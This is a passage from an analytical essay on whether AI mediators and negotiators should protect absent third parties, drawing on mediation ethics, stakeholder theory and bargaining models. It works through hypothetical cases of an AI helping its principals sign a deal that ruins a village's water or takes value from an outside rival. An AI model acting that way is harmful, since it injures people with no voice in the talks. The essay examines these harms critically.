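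Nobody yet knows how well the method would work with far larger groups. Menkel-Meadow (2025), in *Can Mediation Be Scaled Up to Facilitate Public Participation in Environmental Decision-Making?*, comments on a plan to use Susskind's approach for disputes over where to build renewable energy plants. She finds the plan promising but asks whether mediation can work with many more parties than usual. Ten participants form 45 pairs who may disagree, and a hundred form 4,950. Nobody has fully carried out the plan, so she draws no conclusions about its results. She also prefers "interested parties" to "stakeholders", a word she traces to property law and conquest. That choice would matter for the villagers, whose claim does not depend on owning the river.

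### Two reasons to protect outsiders

Susskind conflates two reasons for protecting absent people. The practical reason is that outsiders may obstruct an agreement they dislike, so it applies only to people who are able to obstruct one. The moral reason is that an agreement can be unjust to people, and it applies even to those who can do nothing about it.

Suppose the village can sue to stop plan X but would not fight plan Y. The firm gains 60 from X only if the plan survives in court, and 45 from Y. Leaving legal costs aside, the firm will prefer Y only if it thinks the village has more than a 25% chance of winning. The council gains 40 from X and 35 from Y, so its threshold is 12.5%. If the village had a 10% chance, both would still prefer X, although the village would lose the same 80 if X went ahead.

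Advice based on the practical reason therefore tends to sort people by power. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, tells trainers that groups with great influence must be primary stakeholders, since they are unlikely to accept a solution reached without them. It says other people can contribute through surveys, focus groups and community meetings. This is sensible advice for making an agreement last, but it gives no reason to consult people who could never threaten the agreement, such as future generations.

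Stulberg accepts the practical reason, so he and Susskind disagree about powerless groups. Looking back at three environmental mediations from the 1970s, Susskind complained that the parties may have considered groups that could disrupt the deal, while "inarticulate or powerless groups" had no representation. The duty he assigns mediators to withdraw from an unjust agreement covers these groups too.

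He says little in defence of the moral reason, but one argument for it is that the mediator is partly responsible for the village's loss if the firm and the council could not have agreed without help. The parties' consent does not excuse the mediator, because the villagers did not consent. Stulberg could answer that the driver who brings the council to the meeting also helps to cause the loss, and nobody blames the driver. But a driver does not suggest terms or talk a reluctant council into signing. This answer becomes weaker the more a mediator shapes the deal, and AI mediators often draft the terms themselves.

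The two men were closer on this by 2011. Stulberg told the panel that self-determination does not entitle people to do whatever they want, because they belong to a political community and other people's lives limit their choices. He still thought the parties, not the mediator, should take responsibility for those limits. In a later book on mediators' ethics, Omer Shapira argues that mediators have obligations to the public as well as to the parties.

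### Whether the parties would still trust the mediator

Susskind admits that a mediator who intervenes this much may struggle to appear neutral and keep the parties' trust. Since 1981 he and others have offered several replies to people who think this drawback is too serious.

One argument is that no mediator is neutral anyway. In the panel discussion published by Mayer and colleagues, Bernard Mayer said that mediators inevitably affect the outcome, whatever they believe about neutrality. A review in the Massachusetts Bar Association's *Just How Important Is Neutrality in Mediation* points to a bias towards settlement, which can do harm when important stakeholders are missing. Both observations are fair, but they do not answer Stulberg's main worry, because the firm can tell a mediator who wants a settlement from one who wants water treatment, and it will confide less in the second.

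Another reply relies on the parties' informed consent. Brown cites the law professor Donald Weckstein, who thinks a mediator may intervene more actively if the parties know this and choose to go ahead. This deals with any charge of deception, and Stulberg would object only to calling the service mediation. But it does less to protect the village, because a firm that wants plan X will hire another mediator. Brown sees this problem and suggests that mediators may need an obligation to raise outside interests, to prevent "a race to the bottom".

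Susskind later replied that a mediator can favour a good outcome without favouring either side. He wants results that are fair, efficient, stable and wise, and he pursues them by asking questions. Stulberg accepted the first three as signs of a good process but rejected "wise", because calling a deal wise judges its content. In the quarry case, both would ask whether the village could stop plan X. They differ only if the answer is no, when Susskind would still go on to ask about the village and Stulberg would not. That further question alone seems unlikely to ruin the firm's trust, although repeated hints about water treatment might.

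John McCrory, a law professor whose experience was in labour disputes, doubted that the system would survive such changes. In *Environmental Mediation*, he wrote that parties might avoid a mediator with these duties, whatever the process was called, and that qualified people might refuse the work if dissatisfied groups could sue them. Some of this now looks too pessimistic. In Boston Review, Susskind counted hundreds of documented successes in environmental dispute resolution, and Zeinemann reports that many environmental mediators take responsibility for getting a good result. But those mediators worked without the kind of accountability Susskind proposed, so their success does not show that parties would accept it.

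Mayer thought both sides of the debate expected too much of the mediator. Mediators have little power to make an outcome fair, he said, and the people who design the process have more. He described an Alaskan study of child protection cases that randomly assigned some families to three hours of preparation with the mediator. Those families had better discussions, were more satisfied and reached longer-lasting agreements. The families took part in the talks, so the study is evidence about weak parties, not absent ones. Still, it supports Susskind's wish to spend money on weaker groups before bargaining starts. In AI mediation, the developer designs the process and can make the system ask about outsiders before it receives any offers.

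### How to hold an AI mediator to account

Susskind calls mediators accountable when people affected by their work can effectively criticise, sue or dismiss them. He considers three ways of giving people that power, and each would work differently for AI.

Licensing is the option he likes least. People with no mediation training had handled more than half of the documented environmental cases, often because they held some position the parties respected. Many of them would never mediate again, so threatening to take away their licence would have little effect. No central body certified environmental mediators when he wrote in Boston Review, although slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Negotiation and Dispute Resolution in the Public Sector* (2021) list a professional association and a legal framework among the changes of the previous thirty years.

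His objections mostly don't apply to AI mediators. One model may mediate thousands of disputes, so its developer would care a great deal about losing a licence. A licensing body could also run the model through the same invented disputes before each release and count how often it noticed the absent party. The body would first need a standard for treating absent parties properly, and human mediation has little it could copy. *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* (Waldman, 2026) discusses the American Bar Association's latest guidance on mediation, from October 2025, which deals with truthfulness and with parties who have no lawyer. Both topics concern people in the talks.

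Susskind prefers to attach mediators to government agencies or courts. Legislation would spell out their duties, and regulators and the businesses they regulate would choose the mediators jointly. Candidates might have to disclose their views on protecting underrepresented groups. An AI mediator could meet this disclosure requirement unusually well, since a court could publish the AI's full instructions. But agencies are often parties to the dispute themselves. In the quarry talks, a mediator that answered to the town council would be no safeguard for the village. Most of the disputes people bring to an AI will also never reach a court.

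Susskind thinks the most effective method is an informed public that can demand fair behaviour, but he expects this to take a long time. It depends on open sessions, money for weaker groups and elected officials whom people can blame. Private conversations with an AI mediator offer none of these. A developer could publish figures on how often its system raised outside interests and what the parties did next, without revealing any single dispute. These figures would help researchers and campaigners more than the villagers, who still would not know that anyone was discussing their water.

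Susskind suggests that mediators who work on a single case have contracts setting out their duties, perhaps backed by insurance. A developer could make a similar promise in its terms of service, but the village could enforce it only if the terms or the law gave outsiders that right. Otherwise, only the firm and the council could complain or switch to another system, and they would have little reason to do either over plan X. Susskind recognized this difficulty in 1981, writing that any such arrangement would be only as effective as the parties to a dispute demanded.

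## The case for counting every affected interest

Susskind's mediator asks about absent people and leaves if the parties will not listen. People who hold the third view think the effects on outsiders should also help decide which agreement the AI works towards. In the quarry talks, the AI would treat the village's loss of 80 under plan X as a reason against the plan, just as it treats the firm's gain of 60 as a reason for it. Business ethicists have argued about a similar view since the 1980s, when they began asking whether a company's managers should serve only its shareholders. Managers, like AI negotiators, act for someone else and make deals that affect many other people.

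### What stakeholder theory claims

R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) made "stakeholder" a standard term in business schools. Freeman defined a stakeholder as any group or person who can affect whether an organisation achieves its goals, or who is affected when it does. The second half covers the village, which may have no power over the quarry firm. But Freeman was writing about strategy, and he accepted that in practice managers must be "willing to ignore certain groups" with little or no impact on the company. The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster drew attention to that remark in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (1991).

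In 1995 Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston separated three claims that writers on stakeholders had been mixing. The descriptive claim is that companies deal with many groups that have their own interests. The instrumental claim is that companies do better when they attend to those groups. The normative claim, about what managers ought to do, is that the groups' interests matter in themselves. Donaldson and Preston considered the normative claim the most basic, and TheorizeIt's *Stakeholder theory* summarises it as saying that all stakeholders' interests are intrinsically valuable.

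The instrumental and normative claims resemble Susskind's practical and moral reasons for protecting outsiders, and evidence for one may not support the other. If a survey found that quarry firms make more money when they ignore the villages downstream, that would count against the instrumental claim, but the villagers' water would matter as much as before. Defenders of the normative claim have drawn on many kinds of moral philosophy. The encyclopedia entry *Normative stakeholder theory* (2026) covers Kantian, Rawlsian, Aristotelian, Habermasian and feminist versions, along with a recent utilitarian reply to the objection that the theory conflicts with the economic case for competitive markets.

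### Who gets attention

*Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) proposes that managers give a group more attention when they see more of three attributes in it. Power is the group's ability to impose its will through force, money or reputation. Legitimacy is a general perception that the group's claim is proper. Urgency means that the claim is important to the group and cannot wait. The table gives the paper's name for each combination of attributes, with invented examples from the quarry talks.

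| Type | Attributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | A bank that could call in the firm's loan but has shown no interest in the quarry |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | People who will live downstream in fifty years |
| Demanding | Urgency | A man who pickets the site every day over an unrelated grudge |
| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | A regulator that has not yet received a complaint |
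| Dangerous | Power, urgency | Someone who threatens to wreck the machinery |
| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | The village |
| Definitive | All three | The town council |

The village has a good claim and needs an answer soon, but it cannot force anyone to respond. Mitchell and colleagues describe the residents and wildlife of Prince William Sound as being in the same position after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil there in 1989. Such groups have to rely on a more powerful ally, such as a government or a court, or on the managers' goodwill. In the quarry talks, the village has no such ally unless the mediator or one of the negotiators takes on the role. People living fifty years from now are in an even weaker position because their claim does not seem urgent.

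A group can also move between categories. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the African National Congress began with an urgent claim against apartheid that South Africa's rulers considered illegitimate. It turned to force, later won recognition around the world, and finally gained powerful allies among foreign investors. The model explains well who paid attention and when, but the claim against apartheid was just as sound in the early years, when the people in charge dismissed it. Even legitimacy in the model means what people perceive, so an AI mediator that ranked outsiders by power, legitimacy and urgency would copy the prejudices of whoever supplied those perceptions.

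### Duties to everyone and duties to one principal

Goodpaster distinguishes stakeholder analysis, which means identifying who a decision affects and how, from stakeholder synthesis, which means deciding what to do about them. An AI could do the analysis perfectly, with a full page on the village's water, and still recommend plan X. Goodpaster adds that a manager who lists powerless groups may care about how the decision affects them, while one who lists only powerful groups may be worried about what those groups could do to the company.

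Goodpaster describes two obvious ways for managers to take other groups' interests into account, and finds fault with both. In the strategic version, managers consider other groups only as a means of serving shareholders, which leaves out ethics. In the multi-fiduciary version, managers owe every group the kind of loyalty they owe shareholders. He thinks this leaves out business, because the shareholders no longer have anyone working for them in particular. He calls the result a paradox, because going beyond strategy seems both morally necessary and a betrayal of the people who hired the manager. An AI agent equally loyal to the quarry firm and the village would have the same difficulty, since the firm wants plan X and the village is better off with no deal than with X.

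In *The Politics of Stakeholder Theory*, Freeman (1994) replied that there is no paradox unless one starts by treating business decisions and moral decisions as separate. This deals with the supposed contradiction, but the firm's agent still has to choose between 60 for its principal and something less.

Goodpaster's own solution is more useful for that choice. He relies on the legal maxim *nemo dat quod non habet*, which means that nobody can give what they do not have. Shareholders cannot permit managers to do what would be wrong for the shareholders to do themselves. Managers therefore owe special loyalty only to shareholders, but they still owe everyone else the ordinary duties that people owe one another, such as the duty not to injure them. Goodpaster suggests that the principle might extend to lawyers, doctors and other professionals, and it extends just as easily to AI agents. If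 the owner of the quarry firm may not ruin the village's water, the owner cannot authorize an AI to arrange it. The agent can still keep the firm's secrets and press the council hard on price. It is still unclear which losses count as injuries, and a loss of 10 under plan Y might not.

The economist Michael Jensen had a different complaint, arguing in a 2001 article on value maximisation that nobody can maximise several things at once unless they always rise and fall together. Managers told to maximise both profit and market share will at some point find that more of one means less of the other, and the instruction gives them no way to choose between them. Jensen thought stakeholder theory puts managers in this position with a dozen groups at once, so they can justify almost anything. He wanted managers to pursue the firm's long-run value and to treat other groups well where that adds to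 it.

In the quarry example, the firm and the council do best under plan X, and the village does best under Z or no deal, so no plan is best for all three. One option is to weight each interest and add them up, which restores a single goal but requires someone to choose the weights. Another is to pursue one goal within a limit. An AI told to find the largest joint gain that leaves no outsider worse off by more than 20 would choose plan Y without comparing the firm's profit to the village's water. Someone still has to choose the limit, but the rule is definite enough for an owner to check whether the AI followed it.

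Jensen also qualified his rule, arguing that maximising the value of firms serves society when there are no externalities or monopolies, which he expected governments to deal with. Pollution from the quarry is an externality, and the payments to delay generic drugs protected a monopoly. His case for a single goal is therefore weakest for the deals that hurt absent parties most, unless a government has already stepped in.

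### Fairness among people who cooperate

In *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics*, Phillips tries to explain who has a claim on an organisation and why by adapting the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair play. He warns that if everyone is a stakeholder, the word adds nothing. His dissertation, *Stakeholder Theory, Organizational Ethics and a Principle of Stakeholder Fairness*, sets out the full conditions: a scheme must benefit everyone who takes part, require each of them to contribute or give something up, and be one where some could enjoy the benefits without doing their share. Those who voluntarily accept the benefits then owe the others duties of fairness, in proportion to what they have accepted.

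This explains why a company owes more to its workers and suppliers than to passers-by. It also excludes many of the people who most need protection. Phillips argues that the natural environment and social activists are not stakeholders in their own right, because the company has accepted nothing from them and they have not joined its cooperative scheme. The villagers have a claim of fairness if they work at the quarry or maintain the road to it, but not if they simply live downstream.

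Phillips offers such outsiders three other kinds of protection. A group that can help or harm the company deserves attention for that reason, though this doesn't protect groups without that power. An outsider may also matter because a stakeholder cares about it, as when a local community cares about its river. Finally, Phillips says that stakeholder duties are only part of morality, so a company may still have a duty not to harm the environment needlessly.

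The last of these matters most for strangers, and it suggests a distinction that the phrase "counting every interest" obscures. People who helped produce a gain may be owed a share of it, while those who did not help may have no claim to a share but can still object to being made worse off to produce it. On Phillips's account, a village of strangers would have no complaint about plan Z, under which it gains and loses nothing, but would have a serious complaint about plan X.

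### When everyone is affected

Political theorists have a similar dispute about who should have a say in public decisions. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) state the principle in its usual form, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. They trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's legal code. Robert Dahl, whose version started much of the modern debate, thought it was probably the best general rule of inclusion available, but he saw that heavy taxpayers could use it to demand extra votes. A friend in Latin America had also told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections.

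Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle leads much further than its supporters had noticed. If only the people a decision actually affects should have a say, nobody knows who they are until the decision is made. The village had a right to take part if the firm and the council go on to choose plan X, but not if they choose plan Z, which leaves it unaffected. Including everyone affected by any plan under discussion does not help much, because the people already in the room decide which plans to discuss. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, therefore extends the principle to everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. That is nearly everyone in the world, and he accepts that, ideally, everyone would vote on everything.

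An AI that tried to count everyone could miss the village's loss because of small errors in its estimates for everyone else. Goodin, however, thinks it does no harm to include too many people, because voters with nothing at stake will vote at random and so will not change the result. Something similar seems true when an AI adds up gains and losses, since a person the deal does not affect contributes zero. But the AI has to estimate each person's contribution. Across eight billion people, an average error of one hundred-millionth of a unit in the same direction comes to 80, as much as the village's entire loss under plan X.

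Future people raise another difficulty, since they cannot vote. Parents can look after their children's interests because they know and care about them, but Goodin expects that knowledge and concern to fade over the generations. By his count, someone with two children, whose descendants also have two each, will have 256 descendants in 300 years (ten generations of doubling would actually make it 1,024). Each of those descendants will have as many other ancestors to rely on. He prefers legal duties that limit what the present majority may do, perhaps with a commissioner to complain when the government breaches them. The equivalent for an AI mediator would be a limit on the terms it will help to write.

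The principle does not obviously apply to private bargains. Dahl and Goodin state it for governments alone, but Fung and Gray report that other writers extend it to companies, voluntary associations and even individuals. A rival principle gives a say only to people who must obey the decision. The village would have no say under that principle, because the contract binds only the firm and the council. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the rival principle has serious problems of its own and works best as one part of the all-affected principle.

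People can have influence without having a vote, however. Fung and Gray include weaker forms of influence, such as a rule that decision-makers must review the effects on people outside. They also describe a modest use of the principle as an alarm that prompts an investigation when a decision harms people who have no way to influence it. An AI mediator could do both without including everyone in the world in the quarry talks.

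### What would narrow the circle

Being affected cannot be enough by itself. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Similarly, a competing quarry may lose a lot of money when customers move to the new one, but it had no right to keep those customers, and much of what it loses will reach builders as cheaper stone. Angell and Huseby (2020) point out in *The All Affected Principle* that any complete version of the principle must specify whether it covers every interest or only especially significant ones. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, would limit it to essential interests, which he ties to people's ability to develop themselves and run their own lives. Under that limit, an interest in clean water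 would qualify much more easily than a competitor's interest in its sales.

A minimum size of harm per person would also shorten the list, but it could exclude large harms spread across many people. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that delayed generic drugs cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year, which is about $11 per person. Any sensible cut-off would therefore have to include total harm too. Fung and Gray discuss giving people influence in proportion to how strongly a decision affects them, which avoids a sharp line but requires much better estimates.

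Probability can also change which plan has the higher total. Suppose waste from the quarry has only a one in four chance of reaching the river. The village's expected loss falls from 80 to 20 under plan X and from 10 to 2.5 under plan Y. Plan X then has the higher total, 80 to 77.5. Villagers with no other source of water could reasonably reply that a one in four chance of disaster is worse for them than a small but certain loss.

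That reply appeals to vulnerability. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin argued that we have special responsibilities to people who depend on what we do, even if we never made them a promise. This suits absent parties better than Phillips's account because it starts from their dependence. It would justify giving more weight to villagers who rely on wells than to those who could switch to a mains supply.

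Consent, by contrast, weakens a claim. Someone who bought a cheap house beside the planned pit, knowing about the plan, has a weaker complaint than someone whose family has always lived there. But the two considerations can conflict, because the people most likely to accept a small payment for polluted water are those who can least afford to refuse it. An AI that treated every acceptance as settling the matter would protect the poorest villagers least.

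### How writers on AI assistants have used these ideas

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) describes alignment, the task of making AI act in accordance with human values, as a relationship that includes society as well as the AI, its user and its developer. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these four parties at another's expense. An assistant that helped the firm and the council to sign plan X would probably be favouring its users at society's expense. An assistant can also be misaligned because it restricts its user too heavily for some collective purpose.

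Gabriel and colleagues say that an intuitive sense of proportion will often be enough to recognise a failure. That seems right for plan X, where the village loses 80 so that the parties can have 20 more than under Y. It helps less with plan Y, which leaves the village slightly worse off than no deal and everyone else much better off. In a footnote, they recognise that other societies, the environment, animals and future people also have a stake, but they leave those claims for later work.

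Some later work focuses more on the user. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) takes up a later version of the four-party model, in which Gabriel and Geoff Keeling draw attention to assistants that serve the developer at the user's expense. The paper proposes holding developers to duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour towards users. A developer could fulfil all four duties even if its assistant negotiated plan X.

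*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as relative to a chosen set of principals, the people whose objectives the system is supposed to meet. The same mediator could be well aligned with the firm and the council but badly aligned with a group that included the village. The paper argues that a fair procedure for setting objectives cannot fully solve the alignment problem, since people can agree on a procedure and still end up with a misaligned system. It considers choosing which people and values to serve a central part of the task.

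*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that AI should follow standards that the people concerned could fairly agree on despite wanting different things. On one version of fairness, everyone must gain compared with a fair starting point. If the village's starting point is clean water, plan X fails, and so does plan Y unless the firm or the council makes up the loss. The paper accepts compensation for harm as one kind of fair agreement. Under plan Y, the firm could pay the village 10 and keep 35, which is still more than the 30 it would get from plan Z. Any payment above 10 would leave the village better off too. But the firm and the council would have to ask the villagers whether they would take the money, and at present no one in the talks has any reason to ask.

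## What bargaining theory shows about people outside the deal

The firm and the council may ask without being told to. Switching from plan X to plan Y would save the village 70 and cost the two parties only 20 between them, so a deal could leave everyone better off, and somebody may arrange one. If free bargaining reliably produced such deals, an AI negotiator could serve its principal alone and trust other people's bargaining to protect the village. Economists have studied this possibility since 1960. Their models support it only for outsiders who join the talks, and not always for those outsiders.

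### Where the village appears in Nash's solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked what two rational people should agree on when each can refuse. He proposed that, among the agreements that leave neither of them worse off than no deal, they should choose the one with the largest product of their gains over no deal. If an agreement is worth u₁ and u₂ to the parties, and no deal is worth d₁ and d₂, that product is (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

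Nash derived the product rule from four conditions and proved that no other rule meets all four. The parties should not settle for one agreement if another would be better for both. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. The units used to measure a party's gains should not affect the agreement, and neither should removing an option the parties would not have chosen anyway.

In the quarry talks, the product is 60 × 40 = 2,400 for plan X, 45 × 35 = 1,575 for plan Y and 30 × 30 = 900 for plan Z, so the solution is X. The calculation leaves out the village's loss of 80, so the solution would still be X if the loss were 8,000.

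A different formula would not help the village. X is better than Y and Z for both the firm and the council, so any rule that meets Nash's first condition will select it. The village can change the result only by changing something the parties care about. If a court would fine the firm 40 for the pollution under plan X, the firm's gain from X drops to 20, the product falls to 800, and Y then has the highest product.

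The result also changes if every plan needs the village's consent and all three can make side payments. The best plan is then Y, which has the largest total, 70. Nash's rule splits that total equally, so each of them gains 23⅓. The firm and the council would together have to pay the village 33⅓, which covers its loss of 10 and its 23⅓ share of the total.

Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient for a group when no change could make one member better off without making another worse off. Plan X is Pareto efficient for the firm and the council. Without side payments, it is also Pareto efficient for the firm, the council and the village together, because a move to Y would leave the firm 15 worse off. An AI mediator could therefore truthfully report that it had found an efficient agreement. If the village can pay the firm and the council to accept Y, plan X is no longer efficient for the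 three, so the argument that bargaining protects outsiders depends heavily on side payments.

### Coase's argument, with and without the village

The economist Ronald Coase made that argument in 1960. One of his examples was a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. He argued that the two will end up with the number of cattle that produces the most total value, whichever of them the law favours, because any other number leaves a gain they could share. George Stigler later named this result the Coase theorem.

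The Coase theorem requires that everyone know who holds the legal right, and that everyone affected take part and be able to make side payments. Finding one another, bargaining and enforcing the agreement must cost nothing. People must also know, or be able to find out, what each plan is worth to the others.

Suppose these conditions hold and the village has a legal right to clean water. Under plan X, the firm and the council would have to pay the village at least 80 for its consent and would keep at most 20 of their joint gain. Under plan Y, they would have to pay at least 10 and would keep at most 70. Plan Z would leave them 60 and does not require the village's permission, since it does not affect the water. They choose Y and pay the village between 10 and 20, because at any higher price they would do better with Z.

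Now suppose the law lets the firm and the council pollute. They would sign X unless somebody made them a better offer. The village would pay up to 70 for a switch to Y, and the parties would accept anything above 20. The village would not pay for a further switch to Z, which would save it another 10 but cost the parties another 20, so the result is again Y.

But the village fares very differently in the two cases. With the right to clean water, it ends up between 0 and 10 better off than with no deal. Without the right, it ends up between 30 and 80 worse off, because it has to buy its own protection. Coase's argument is about the total, and by that measure a deal in which the village pays 60 to avoid a loss of 70 is a success.

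If the village is absent, neither version works, because the firm and the council compare 100 with 80 and sign X. A legal right does not change this if the villagers never learn of the deal or cannot afford to go to court. Coase's argument assumes that everyone affected takes part in the bargaining, so it can't show that absent parties will be safe.

Even people who are present may fail to reach Y if they hide what they know. The firm could claim that water treatment would cost it 75 when the true figure is 15, hoping for a larger payment, and the village might refuse. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each have private information about what a trade is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether they should trade at all, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

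### How a third party can unsettle a deal

Including the village in the negotiations may create a different problem. In 1981, Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example in which three firms have full information and no transaction costs, yet can't settle on an agreement. Two factories, A and B, pollute a laundry, C. The table gives their profits in each period.

| Who works together | Joint profit |
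|---|---|
| A alone | $3,000 |
| B alone | $8,000 |
| C alone | $24,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 |
| All three | $40,000 |

The three firms earn the most in total, $40,000, if the laundry pays both factories to close. If only two firms cooperate, the three earn a total of $39,000, whichever firm is left out. The extra $1,000 ought to be enough to get all three to cooperate.

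But an agreement among all three will last only if no pair can do better by leaving. If a, b and c are the firms' shares, then a + b must be at least $15,000, a + c at least $31,000 and b + c at least $36,000. Adding the three conditions counts each share twice, so the total must be at least half of $82,000, or $41,000, but the firms have only $40,000. Game theorists use the term "core" for the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by leaving, and here the core is empty.

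In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase retraces how Aivazian and Callen thought bargaining among three parties would go. Suppose A gets $4,750, B gets $9,750 and C gets $25,500. B and C have $35,250 between them but could make $36,000 by dealing only with each other, so they leave A out and take, say, $10,000 and $26,000. A is back to the $3,000 it makes alone. A and B now have $13,000 between them but could make $15,000 together, so B leaves C for A. C is left with $24,000 and has good reason to make A an offer, so the bargaining never ends.

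The law matters in this example, contrary to the theorem. The trouble arises because the law lets the factories pollute without paying. If they had to compensate the laundry in full, the laundry would be guaranteed $40,000. No arrangement produces more than that in total, so the factories would have nothing left after paying and would close.

Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He worked through six rounds of the endless bargaining, assuming that each new pair splits its gain equally, and found that the firms' average profits settle at about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. Each firm's share of the original three-way deal was higher, so all three have a reason to keep that deal in place. He proposed penalties that would leave the firms so little to gain from leaving that none would. A factory that reopened would owe the laundry $10,000 per period, and if the laundry made a separate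 deal with one factory, it would owe the other $20,000.

This seems a good answer for firms that can sign long contracts and get a court to enforce them. It also gives a mediator a useful role, since a deal with more parties may need more carefully written penalties. Coase was less interested in defending the theorem than its name suggests. He thought a world without transaction costs was worth studying only as a step towards understanding the real one, and compared people who dwelt on it to augurs inspecting "the entrails of a goose".

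The quarry deal does not have an empty core. Suppose the village has no right to clean water and pays the firm 15 and the council 5 for plan Y, which leaves the firm with 60 and the council with 40. The firm and the council could get no more than that combined 100 by returning to X. The village could instead pay one of them to abandon the project, but that pair would then have a total of 0, whereas under Y the village and the firm have a total of 30, and the village and the council have 10. Nobody, therefore, gains by leaving the deal. Whether adding a party unsettles a deal depends on the figures.

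### A penalty clause that an outsider pays for

Coase's penalties bind firms that have agreed to them. In 1987 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed that two parties can also use a penalty to take money from somebody who was not there when they signed.

In the version for students in Georgiadis's *Module 8*, a buyer wants one unit of a product and values it at 1. The present seller can make it for ½. A rival may enter the market later, and its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer and seller know this range but will not learn the actual cost.

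Without a contract, the rival enters if its cost is below ½, which happens half the time. It wins the buyer by charging ½, the lowest price the seller could match. If the rival stays out, the seller charges the buyer's full value of 1. The buyer and the seller each gain ½ half the time, or ¼ on average. The rival's average profit is ⅛.

Now the seller offers a contract with a price and a penalty the buyer must pay for buying elsewhere. To win the buyer, the rival can charge at most q, the price minus the penalty. The rival enters only if its cost is below q, which happens with probability q. If it enters, the buyer and seller together gain 1 − q, since the penalty only passes between them. If it stays out, they gain ½. Their average gain is q(1 − q) + ½(1 − q) = ½ + ½q − q², which is largest when q is ¼.

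*Entry Deterrence and Predation*, another set of lecture notes, gives terms that achieve this, with a price of ¾ and a penalty of ½. The buyer pays ¾ in total whether or not the rival enters, and so gains ¼, as before.

| | No contract | With the contract | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival enters | ½ | ¼ | −¼ |
| Buyer's average gain | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| Seller's average gain | ¼ | 5/16 | +1/16 |
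| Rival's average gain | ⅛ | 1/32 | −3/32 |
| Total | ⅝ | 19/32 | −1/32 |

If the product is worth $3,200 to the buyer, the contract gains the seller $200 and loses the rival $300, so total value falls by $100. This loss occurs when the rival's cost is between $800 and $1,600, because the rival could make the product for less than the seller but the penalty keeps it out. The seller takes all of the joint gain from the contract because it makes one offer, which the buyer can only accept or refuse.

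The quarry firm would be just as happy if plan X left the water clean, since the pollution is only a by-product. In Aghion and Bolton's contract, by contrast, all of the gain is taken from the rival. An AI negotiator told to look for clauses that raise the joint gain could find this one without intending to harm anyone, and both principals would have reason to approve it.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the buyer and the seller knew the rival's cost, they could set the penalty to take nearly all its profit without keeping it out. This would hurt the rival but waste nothing. The result also requires the buyer and seller to stick to the contract. Georgiadis explains that if they can freely renegotiate after the rival makes an offer, they will accept any price up to ½. The rival, expecting this, will offer ½, and the penalty will take nothing from it. Spier and Whinston (1995),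 in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, confirm that the result fails under renegotiation alone. But they find that the result returns if the seller can also make an investment that pays off only if the buyer stays, provided that the rival has market power and the parties can observe the seller's cost but can't prove it in court.

A seller can also exclude a rival completely by paying only some of its customers to sign exclusive contracts. Georgiadis gives an example with three buyers. Without competition, the seller earns 9 from each buyer, and each buyer is 12 worse off. A rival will enter only if at least two buyers are free to deal with it, so the seller can keep it out by paying two buyers slightly more than 12 each to sign. This costs the seller about 24, and it earns 27 from all three. The two who sign lose nothing, while the third gets no payment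 and loses 12.

If the seller approaches the buyers one at a time, it doesn't have to pay any of them. The first buyer knows that if he refuses, the seller will still find it worthwhile to sign the other two. Refusing gains him nothing, so he may as well sign for free. The second buyer is then in the same position.

### Why an offer to everyone may not be enough

The third buyer's loss is part of a more general pattern. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, models one principal who makes separate offers to any number of people, each of whom cares about the deals the others sign. (The "principal" here is the person making the offers, not someone a negotiator represents.) The principal makes the offers publicly and must honor them. The recipients then accept or refuse at the same time, and where more than one outcome is possible, Segal assumes the one the principal prefers.

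The principal has to give each person at least what that person would get by refusing while everyone else accepts. This leaves her with the total value of all the deals minus the sum of those refusal payoffs. She can therefore profit either by increasing the total or by reducing what people get if they refuse.

A buyer can profit from putting land to a less valuable use when each sale lowers the value of the other owner's land. In an invented example, two neighbouring farms are worth 50 each to their owners. A quarry firm could earn 80 from a pit across both, so the land is worth more as farms. A pit on only one farm would earn nothing but would reduce the value of the other farm to 20. If each farmer expects the other to sell, each will accept 20. The firm then pays 40 and makes a profit of 40, while the farmers are 60 worse off between them. If the farmers might both hold out, the firm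 can offer one of them slightly more than 50 and the other slightly more than 20. The first gains by selling whatever the other does, and the second, expecting that sale, sells too. The firm still makes nearly 10.

Segal proves that when deals do not affect people who refuse, the principal chooses what is best for the whole group. There tends to be too much trade when deals harm people who refuse, as with the farms, and too little when deals benefit them. The proof assumes that the total value depends only on the overall amount of trade, and that everyone trades in the same increments. It establishes the direction of any error, but not that an error must occur.

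When offers are secret, the principal can no longer promise one person that she will not make a harmful deal with the next. Segal's example is a supplier who sells to two competing shops. Once the first shop has bought its stock, the supplier and the second shop gain by agreeing on a larger order, which lowers the price the first shop can charge.

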